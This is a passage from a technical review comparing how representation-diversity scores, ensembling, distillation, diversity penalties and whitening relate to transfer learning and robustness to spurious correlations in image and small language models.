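| Convolutional networks | 99 | 80 | 26 | 73 |
| Vision transformers | 27 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 126 | 92 | 40 | 85 |

Choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have been a mistake in most cases, and the geometric rule avoided it. But always taking the older weights would have been right 85 times, only seven fewer than the rule. The whole difference comes from a single network, a Wide ResNet, which was the only one for which the rule chose the newer weights. Those weights did better on eight of the nine datasets.

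The comparisons aren't independent either. Each pair of weights appears nine times, and the newer weights often came from similar changes to the training recipe, such as stronger augmentation or label smoothing (training towards slightly less certain labels). Such a change could confound the comparisons by reducing both effective dimension and transfer, just as batch size and the amount of text confounded effective rank in Kulkarni and colleagues' language models.

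For vision transformers, the rule did worse than chance. Here, the "older" weights come from fitting only a linear head on a pretrained network, and the "newer" ones from fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet. In the largest transformer, fine-tuning lowered the effective dimension from 9.9 to 8.3 but improved transfer on seven datasets, with one tie. So the score can drop clearly even when the features become better for new tasks.

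The new task's distance from ImageNet also seems to matter. For ten convolutional networks, the rule favoured the older weights. These did better for all ten networks on flowers, food, cars, aircraft and skin lesions, but for only two on pets. Telling pets apart is close to the networks' original task, so specialising in ImageNet does little harm there.

Simpler scores did about as well as the ones Chou and colleagues chose. The researchers also tried numerical rank, participation ratio, neural collapse and distances within classes, alone and two at a time. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 76%, though the rules may have applied to different pairs. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned entire networks on flowers and cars, some networks with the older weights learned faster at first, but both sets ended up at a similar level.

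### Corrupted images

Chou and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted versions of the same images, including noise, fog, changed brightness and image compression. The classes were the same, so they used the original heads. Accuracy on the clean test images was the best predictor, though it sometimes failed. The geometric scores were inconsistent across types of corruption, and the link between compressed classes and poor performance disappeared.

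In the 2025 experiments, the richest training hurt transfer to CIFAR-100 but not accuracy on corrupted images, so no single score would have predicted both trends correctly.

We would expect this from the table of shifts. Information about differences within a class doesn't help a head that has learned to ignore them. The head benefits when the features for the original classes survive the corruption, but a score computed on clean images doesn't measure whether they do. Ding and colleagues' similarity indices had the same problem on corrupted CIFAR-10, where their correlations with accuracy were close to zero.

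### A score that cannot detect the core feature

There is a reason to doubt that within-class scores will predict what happens when a spurious correlation breaks. Suppose the label is the type of bird, c, and the background, s, agrees with it 95% of the time. Let t and u be two unrelated properties, such as the lighting and the camera angle. All four take the values +1 and −1 equally often. Compare the representations (c, s, t) and (s, t, u):

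| Measure | (c, s, t) | (s, t, u) |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class participation ratio, ordinary data | 1.37 | 2.36 |
| Best accuracy of a linear head, ordinary data | 100% | 95% |
| Best accuracy of a linear head, group-balanced data | 100% | 50% |

The representation without the bird has the higher participation ratio. Within a class, c is the same for every image, so it adds nothing to the score. The lighting and camera angle each add a full direction, and the background adds a little because of the exceptions. Real core features do vary within a class, since gulls and pelicans are both waterbirds but look different. But a score that counts variation within classes will still tend to give more weight to information the label doesn't depend on.

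Ordinary accuracy does differ between the two representations, by five percentage points. This agrees with Izmailov and colleagues' finding that, on most of their datasets, accuracy on the training distribution tracked worst-group accuracy after retraining. Chou and colleagues suggest that low effective dimension and utility are signs of shortcut learning, but none of their tests involves a known spurious correlation that stops holding.

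### Large learning rates

The closest evidence on broken spurious correlations concerns a different property, compressibility. In Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, the experimenters varied the learning rate, the size of the steps by which training changes the weights. They measured accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation, along with two kinds of compressibility:

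- Prunability is the share of this accuracy that the network keeps after losing some of its neurons or filters, averaged over deleting from 10% to 90%.
- Activation compressibility measures how well the largest tenth of a vector's entries approximates the whole vector. If z is the vector and y is a copy with all other entries set to zero, the score is 1 − ‖z − y‖ / ‖z‖.

Both tended to rise with the learning rate, as did accuracy. The table gives the lowest and highest values over the learning rates tried. For CelebA, accuracy is measured on the worst group.

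| Images | Network | Accuracy without the correlation | Prunability | Activation compressibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | fully connected | 72.7–76.1% | 0.94–0.97 | 0.29–0.39 |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 68.3–91.5% | 0.25–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |
| Digit with photograph | ResNet-18 | 26.2–47.5% | 0.31–0.74 | 0.29–0.34 |
| Two digits, one brighter | ResNet-50 | 42.0–95.7% | 0.23–0.50 | 0.16–0.26 |
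| CelebA | Swin (a vision transformer) | 40.9–48.2% | 0.34–0.61 | 0.27–0.58 |

Within an architecture, the more robust networks were thus usually more compressible, but this pattern did not hold between architectures. On coloured digits, the fully connected network was far more prunable than ResNet-18, but its best accuracy was 15 points lower. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was only 48.2% even at the best learning rate. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% with a different network by refitting its head.

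We can't conclude that robust networks have low-rank representations, because compressibility and rank are different. If a layer has 64 neurons, exactly one is active for each input, and each is active equally often, then every vector has a single nonzero entry and activation compressibility is perfect. Yet together the vectors spread equally in 63 directions. If the layer instead consists of 64 copies of the background feature, the rank is 1, but all entries of each vector are equally large, so the best tenth of them (seven entries) gives an activation compressibility of only 0.06.

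Prunability is also a separate property. Deleting half of the 64 copies loses no information, while deleting half of the neurons that take turns activating loses the information about every input that activated a deleted neuron. So we can't tell from Barsbey and colleagues' results whether effective rank rose or fell with robustness.

Compressibility also doesn't seem to cause the robustness. Some learning rates were large enough to improve accuracy and prunability but not to make the activations sparser. Averaging the weights of several networks also produced a model in which robustness and compressibility did not go together. Prunability, as defined here, is measured on test data in which the correlation is already broken, so it can't be used to predict robustness beforehand.

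Barsbey and colleagues propose another explanation. A network usually learns the simple spurious feature first and then gets the exceptions wrong. A large learning rate makes the weights and output scores grow quickly, so the network is soon very confident in these mistakes. The training loss punishes confident mistakes heavily. If the score of the predicted class exceeds that of the other class by m, the loss is

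- log(1 + eᵐ) for an exception, which is roughly m when m is large
- log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) for any other example, which is roughly e⁻ᵐ

Suppose 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, as in the coloured digits. They contribute about 10% of the total loss when m = 1 and 95% when m = 5. At m = 5, training therefore concentrates on the exceptions almost as if they had extra weight. Qiu and colleagues calculated that a spurious feature slows the learning of the core one, but they assumed that the network had the correct confidence, and overconfidence changes that balance.

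In the experiments, exceptions' peak share of the training loss correlated very strongly with accuracy after the correlation was removed. However, computing this share requires knowing which examples are exceptions.

Larger learning rates also increased class separation, which complicates the idea that diversity brings robustness. This measure rises as the vectors of each class become more alike relative to those of other classes. For ResNet-18 on coloured digits, it ranged from 0.21 to 0.64. Chou and colleagues found that compressed classes predict poor transfer to new classes. The two studies used different scores and networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a representation that helps when a spurious correlation breaks may do worse when the classes change.

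### Scores that use group labels

Scores computed with group labels can measure the spurious feature directly. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) estimated how much information a representation contains about the label and how much about the spurious feature. They also defined an alignment loss, the average distance between the vectors of two groups that share a label but differ in the spurious feature, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

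They first trained networks on coloured digits with an increasingly strong link between colour and label. As the link grew stronger, worst-group accuracy fell, the alignment loss rose and the representation held more information about colour. Accuracy fell especially sharply once the representation held more information about colour than about the label, even if it still held plenty about the label.

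A theorem explains part of this. If a head's weights are bounded, it cannot give very different scores to nearby vectors, so groups that lie close together must have similar losses. For each class,

worst-group loss − average loss ≤ B × L × (alignment loss) + sampling error

where B bounds the norm of the head's weight matrix and L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the scores. The guarantee is weak for small groups. For the 56 waterbirds on land, at 95% confidence, the sampling error alone is 73% of the largest possible loss. The alignment loss also depends on scale, since halving every vector halves it without changing what a head can do with twice the weights.

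The most informative comparison is between four versions of a training method on Waterbirds. All four pull together the vectors of images from the same class and push others apart, but they differ in which images they compare. Three use an initial model's predictions as a stand-in for the unknown background.

| Images that the method pushes apart | Worst-group accuracy | Information about the bird | Information about the background | Alignment loss |
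|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different class, no use of the initial predictions | 62.3% | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.693 |
| Different class | 82.2% | 0.359 | 0.160 | 0.622 |
| Same initial prediction | 86.1% | 0.350 | 0.016 | 0.667 |
| Different class and same initial prediction | 88.5% | 0.356 | 0.002 | 0.602 |

The four representations contain almost the same amount of information about the bird, but their worst-group accuracy differs by 26 points. Worst-group accuracy rises steadily as information about the background disappears, so a richness score that counted both features would rank the networks in reverse order of robustness. The alignment loss ranks them correctly except that it swaps the two middle rows.

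However, these accuracies come from the original heads. Information about the background harms a head that relies on it, but a head refitted on balanced data may be able to ignore it. That would explain why Izmailov and colleagues found little difference between standard and robust training after refitting. Zhang and colleagues' scores may therefore mostly predict reliance (the third premise) and be less useful for predicting whether the core feature is available.

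LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, applied a spectral measure to each group separately. They fine-tuned networks on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI, using training data balanced by class where necessary. For each group they computed the covariance matrix of its vectors and took the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. Then they compared the groups within each class:

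spectral ratio = λ₁ of the minority group / λ₁ of the majority group

The ratio was at least 1 for every class in every run, except one class in one CelebA run. Minority groups thus spread out more along their main direction than majority groups with the same label. In most cases, the class with the largest ratio also had the largest gap in accuracy between its groups. The group with the largest eigenvalue overall was always a minority group, but not always the one with the lowest accuracy.

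Sample size could explain part of the difference, because small samples tend to inflate the largest eigenvalue and minority groups are small by definition. The ratio also compares groups within one network, and LaBonte and colleagues did not use it to rank different networks. A high value means that a minority group is more spread out, which here goes with worse accuracy. Pooling all the images into a single spectrum would hide this difference between groups.

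## Whether making representations richer makes models more robust

Diversity scores and robustness can rise together across networks because one training setting affects both, so experiments that change the representation itself are a better test. Adding features from separately trained networks clearly improved transfer to new classes and also helped with images from a new hospital. When spurious correlations from training no longer held at test time, extra features helped little unless a method other than ordinary training was used to select among them. Rescaling a representation, which adds no features, also raised worst-group accuracy considerably on Waterbirds.

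### Training without weight decay

Zhang and Bottou suspected that weight decay removes features that the training task doesn't need. To test this, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, froze both networks and fitted linear probes for the CIFAR-100 classes. They then repeated the experiment with the two datasets swapped.

| Trained on | Weight decay | Accuracy on the training task | Probe accuracy on the other dataset |
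|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 94.9% | 29.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | no | 91.4% | 49.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 76.8% | 75.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 70.4% | 78.9% |

In both directions, the network that was worse at its own task transferred better. The difference was 20.5 points after training on ten classes and 3 points after training on a hundred. This agrees with Harun and colleagues' finding that more training classes weaken the tunnel.

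Weight decay also changes how strong each feature is, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the missing features were gone or only too weak for the probe to learn. The experiment also doesn't involve a spurious correlation. The closest evidence for spurious correlations is Izmailov and colleagues' CelebA network trained without weight decay, which had the lowest worst-group accuracy before last-layer retraining and the highest after it.

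### Joining separately trained networks

In their main experiment, Zhang and Bottou trained ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed. They froze the networks and joined their feature vectors end to end into one vector of 20,480 entries. They then fitted a single linear probe on this combined vector for each new dataset, including iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs labelled by species.

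| Representation | Entries | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 8,192 | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained together as one network | 8,192 | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four trained separately, then joined | 8,192 | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
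| Ten trained separately, then joined | 20,480 | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

The ten joined networks and the wide network are equally good on ImageNet, but the joined networks are 11 points better on iNaturalist. This is consistent with separate runs producing features that are interchangeable on ImageNet but not on other data. With the deeper ResNet-152, iNaturalist accuracy similarly rose from 39.7% for one network to 52.7% for ten.

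### Extra dimensions and averaging

Joining ten networks also gives the probe ten times as many entries and lets it average out noise that differs between networks. The gain might therefore appear even if every network had the same features.

The wide network is a good control for the number of entries because it has as many as the four joined networks. It also has four times as many parameters as they do, but its iNaturalist accuracy is nearly 8 points lower.

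The four ResNet-50s trained together have the same architecture as the four joined ones, but only one of them learned features that classify ImageNet well. When Zhang and Bottou fitted a separate ImageNet classifier to each of the four parts, the accuracies were 74.3%, 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%. This is evidence that a single training run doesn't use all of a network's capacity for useful features, but it doesn't show how four good networks with identical features would have done. The three weak parts may have helped a little, since the whole network was still 4 points better on iNaturalist than a single ResNet-50.

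Averaging is harder to rule out. It should reduce errors on ImageNet too, so the improvement there gives a rough estimate of its effect. Joining ten networks removed 11% of the errors on ImageNet, 19% on iNaturalist and 24% on CIFAR-100. If averaging removed the same share of errors on every dataset, it would account for about half of the improvement on the new datasets.

Zhang and Bottou also fitted one classifier per network and averaged their outputs. This worked better than a single probe on some new tasks but not others. The comparison can't separate the effect of richer features from that of reduced noise, because averaging the classifiers both pools their features and cancels some of their noise.

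Distillation is a more useful control. It trains one network of the ordinary size to reproduce the predictions of several others, so at test time its representation has no extra entries and there is nothing to average. In one test, a classifier had to tell five unfamiliar bird species apart after seeing one photograph of each. A single ResNet-18 was right 69.2% of the time, while five joined networks and a single ResNet-18 distilled from five networks were each right 76.2% of the time. The distilled network therefore achieved the whole gain with a vector of the usual length. Some of the gain may still come from better training targets, since a network can learn more from another network's graded predictions than from labels alone.

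Two further results suggest that training in a single run loses features. Zhang and Bottou saved five copies of one network during a long run with a large learning rate. On the same bird test, the best copy scored 65.6%, while the five copies joined together scored 73.7%. When they fine-tuned whole networks on iNaturalist, fine-tuning ten joined networks in one run gave 64.4%, hardly better than the 64.2% for one network. Fine-tuning each network separately and then joining them gave 69.1%.

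Training networks separately isn't always better than training them together. Four ResNet-18s trained together on CIFAR-10 with a self-supervised method reached 64.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 63.1% for four trained separately.

### Rich Feature Construction

Random seeds are a haphazard way to get different features. An earlier method, which Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, nicknamed Bonsai, looks for them deliberately:

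1. Train a network in the usual way and sort the training examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network from scratch to minimise the larger of the average losses on these two groups. The first network's features are not enough for this, because they fail on the second group.
3. Sort the examples again by the new network's mistakes, add the two new groups to the list, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.
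4. Train one final network with a separate linear head for each earlier network, each head reproducing that network's predictions. The shared representation then has to contain the features that all of them used.

Both papers tested their methods on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images for tumour detection. The training images come from three hospitals and the test images from another, which may use different equipment and procedures. The table gives accuracy at the test hospital, with settings chosen using only the training hospitals. In every row except the first, the representation is frozen and the head is fitted with standard training.

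| Representation | Accuracy | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 66.6% | 9.8 |
| Two joined | 74.3% | 8.0 |
| Five joined | 75.0% | 2.7 |
| Twenty joined | 76.5% | 0.5 |
| Twenty distilled into one | 73.2% | 2.3 |
| Bonsai, two rounds | 78.2% | 2.6 |
| Bonsai, three rounds | 72.9% | 5.3 |

This is a stricter test than transfer to new classes, because nobody fits a head to images from the new hospital. Averaging clearly explains some of the gain, since the result for twenty networks hardly depends on any one seed. But the distilled network keeps about two thirds of the gain, and two rounds of Bonsai do better than twenty joined networks.

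More rounds did not help. The networks from the first three rounds scored 66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8% on their own, so the third had learned weaker features, and the final network had to fit them into the same number of entries. Accuracy also fell, from 78.2% to 72.8%, when Zhang and colleagues let standard training adjust the two-round representation instead of freezing it.

Nobody identified a spurious feature in these images, so the results may say more about changes in image quality than about broken correlations.

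### A rich representation with the wrong head

The same paper includes a test where colour is a known spurious feature. The task is to predict whether a coloured digit is below five, and the labels are noisy, so the digit itself predicts the label only 75% of the time. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in another, but only 10% in the test set.

A network trained on images without colour scored 72.1% on the test set, while standard training on the coloured images gave 27.3%. A head fitted by standard training on a frozen Bonsai representation scored 35.6%, still far worse than guessing. Information about the digit must have been available in that representation, because six other methods of fitting a model on it reached between 68.4% and 70.4%.

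Five of those six methods use information about which training set each image came from and, in various ways, favour a model that works alike in both sets. This discourages the use of colour, because its reliability varies between the sets while the digit's does not. The sixth ignores the division into sets and penalises large output scores. Standard training does not discourage the use of colour, because colour is the better predictor in both sets. When Zhang and colleagues made the digit more predictive than the colour, a standard head on a Bonsai representation reached 71.7%.

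The representation did matter, since the six methods scored only 43.9% to 54.0% when they started from random weights. But three of them came within about a point of their Bonsai results after the right amount of ordinary training. The experimenters chose all these settings by looking at test accuracy, and the right amount of training would be hard to guess without it.

### Penalising classifiers that use the same features

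Bonsai needs the first network to make mistakes. If the spurious feature always matches the label, there may be none, and the second round has nothing to work with. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, had already proposed a method for this case. They train a set of classifiers at once and penalise every two of them for responding to the same parts of the input. The penalty for classifiers g₁ and g₂ at an input h is

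∇g₁(h) · ∇g₂(h)

Each gradient lists how sensitive the classifier's highest class score is to each entry of h. The dot product is large if both classifiers are sensitive to the same entries in the same way, and zero if their gradients are perpendicular.

They tested the method on collages of four pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph. All four pictures indicated the label in training, but only one did in each test set. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 32 models on each test.

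| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different random seeds only | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| With the gradient penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| Model trained with only that picture informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary models relied on the digit alone. Different seeds gave Zhang and Bottou useful variety on ImageNet, but this result suggests that they won't when one very simple feature is enough. (The test measures reliance, so probes might still have found traces of the other pictures.)

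The penalty produced models that were each usually good on only one test. Nothing in the training data indicates which model to use, so, as Teney and colleagues stress, choosing the robust one requires outside information, such as a few images from the new distribution. The "best" accuracies they report assume a perfect choice.

On photographs of six activities whose usual backgrounds change at test time, the best of 64 models improved from 64.9% to 67.1%. All the models used the same frozen ResNet-50 features, so the gain came from using an existing representation differently. Penalizing the size of each model's outputs, a simpler method, reached 67.0%.

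### Training each network to differ from earlier ones

In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) returned to the case of a perfect spurious feature, using images that join a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Yunis trained a small network, took the three strongest directions of each weight matrix except the last, and then trained a new network that could not use those directions. Yunis repeated this for up to 50 rounds.

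In the first rounds, swapping the digit made nearly every answer wrong, and swapping the vehicle changed nothing. In later rounds, swapping the vehicle caused errors on more than 60% of images, because blocking the strongest directions had forced the networks to use the photograph of the vehicle.

The intervention seems to have changed how much the networks relied on the vehicle far more than how much information about it their activations held. A probe for the vehicle on the combined middle layers was 65.1% accurate for five early networks and 69.3% accurate (standard deviation 3.9 points) for five late networks. So the early networks' activations still held some information about the vehicle, even though the networks ignored it in their answers.

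The method did not scale up. Yunis trained sets of ten ResNet-18s on ten ImageNet classes, joined the networks in each set and fitted probes on CIFAR-100. Blocking directions gave 30.4%, about the same as the 29.8% for networks with different seeds. The blocked networks were as similar to one another by CKA as ordinary ones, probably because they had relearned the same features in other neurons.

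Yunis therefore made similarity part of the training loss:

loss = task loss + γ × average CKA with an earlier network

The average covers several layers, the earlier network is chosen at random for each batch, and γ weights the penalty. This method raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 35.7%, compared with 25.1% for one network four times as wide. It is also the clearest answer to the objection about dimensions and averaging, because both sets contain ten networks of the same size. However, Yunis reports the result for the best of many penalty settings, and ten training classes are far fewer than usual.

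These results concern new classes. The improvement on a spurious correlation came from blocking directions, and the thesis does not report a comparable gain from the similarity penalty.

### Why language models resisted

The CKA penalty did not help small language models. Yunis trained sets of six models on simple stories, averaged each set's predictions and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. Sets trained without the penalty had a loss of 7.68. Sets trained with the penalty or one of its four variants had losses of 7.69 to 7.72, and these differences were within the variation between runs.

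CKA between the language models fell, but CKA between their task gradients stayed high, whereas both had fallen in the image networks. Yunis concludes that the language models had learned to look different while behaving alike. As the rescaling of C showed, CKA can fall sharply without any change in linearly usable information, so a network has easy ways to satisfy the penalty. According to Yunis, the image and language results differ because classifying a few categories leaves a network room to rearrange its features, while predicting text uses most of its capacity.

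Yunis then moved the penalty to the models' outputs, where a difference means that the models behave differently. One loss rewarded predictions that differed from an earlier model's. Others gave more weight to words that an earlier model had got wrong or was unsure about. The results ranged from 7.65 to 7.69. A likely reason is that such losses can't distinguish a new correct prediction from a new mistake. A model may also learn much the same thing from the hard words as from the full text.

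Two aspects of the test could have hidden a benefit. The image experiment fitted a new head on the new classes, but the language experiment kept the original heads, so additional features could help only if those heads already used them well. The models also performed very poorly on Wikipedia. If the loss is in the usual units, a loss of 7.68 corresponds to choosing among about 2,200 equally likely words or word fragments.

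### Whitening before fitting a probe

Holstege and colleagues change the representation without adding anything to it. Whitening subtracts the mean, rotates the vectors onto the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation:

z′ = Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (z − mean)

The columns of U are the eigenvectors and Λ holds the eigenvalues. After whitening, every direction has a variance of 1, so a penalty on large weights no longer favours directions that had high variance. If no direction had zero variance beforehand, whitening is reversible, so the whitened vectors support exactly the same linear predictions as the originals.

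On the representation A = (s, s, s, 0.1c), the earlier penalised probe for the bird c followed the background s when fitted on correlated data, and had only 50% accuracy on balanced data. After whitening, a probe with the same penalty outputs 0.91c and is always right. Whitening doesn't help with B = (s, s, s), because B doesn't contain the bird.

On real data, Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned networks as usual and refitted the head on the training data, using no labels for the spurious feature. Whitening the vectors before refitting raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points on Waterbirds. It also gave a significant improvement on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Scaling each neuron to a variance of 1 without removing correlations gave a worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds 23.6 points lower than whitening did, and so about 10 points lower than leaving the vectors unchanged. A feature spread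 over many correlated neurons still forms a strong direction after such rescaling.

Part of the failure on Waterbirds therefore came from the core feature being weak relative to the background. This also complicates the use of effective rank, because exact whitening raises it to the maximum without adding features to the representation, so a higher effective rank would go with higher worst-group accuracy in this experiment.

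Whitening helps only if the spurious features are the strong ones. On MultiNLI, the whitened classifier moved to weaker directions, but its worst-group accuracy hardly changed. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a strong feature there, or that the task may partly need them. Where the core feature is the strong one, whitening could do harm. It can also inflate directions that contain only noise, especially when the representation has about as many entries as there are images, so Holstege and colleagues correct for this when they estimate the covariance matrix.

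Whitening before DFR brought a further significant gain on Waterbirds but not on CelebA or MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues attribute this to DFR already relying less on strong directions in those two datasets. The amount of data may also matter. The smallest group in their Waterbirds validation set has 13 images, so a group-balanced sample has at most 52, compared with 728 for CelebA and 3,678 for MultiNLI. A sample as small as 52 needs a heavy penalty, and a feature's strength matters most when the penalty is heavy.
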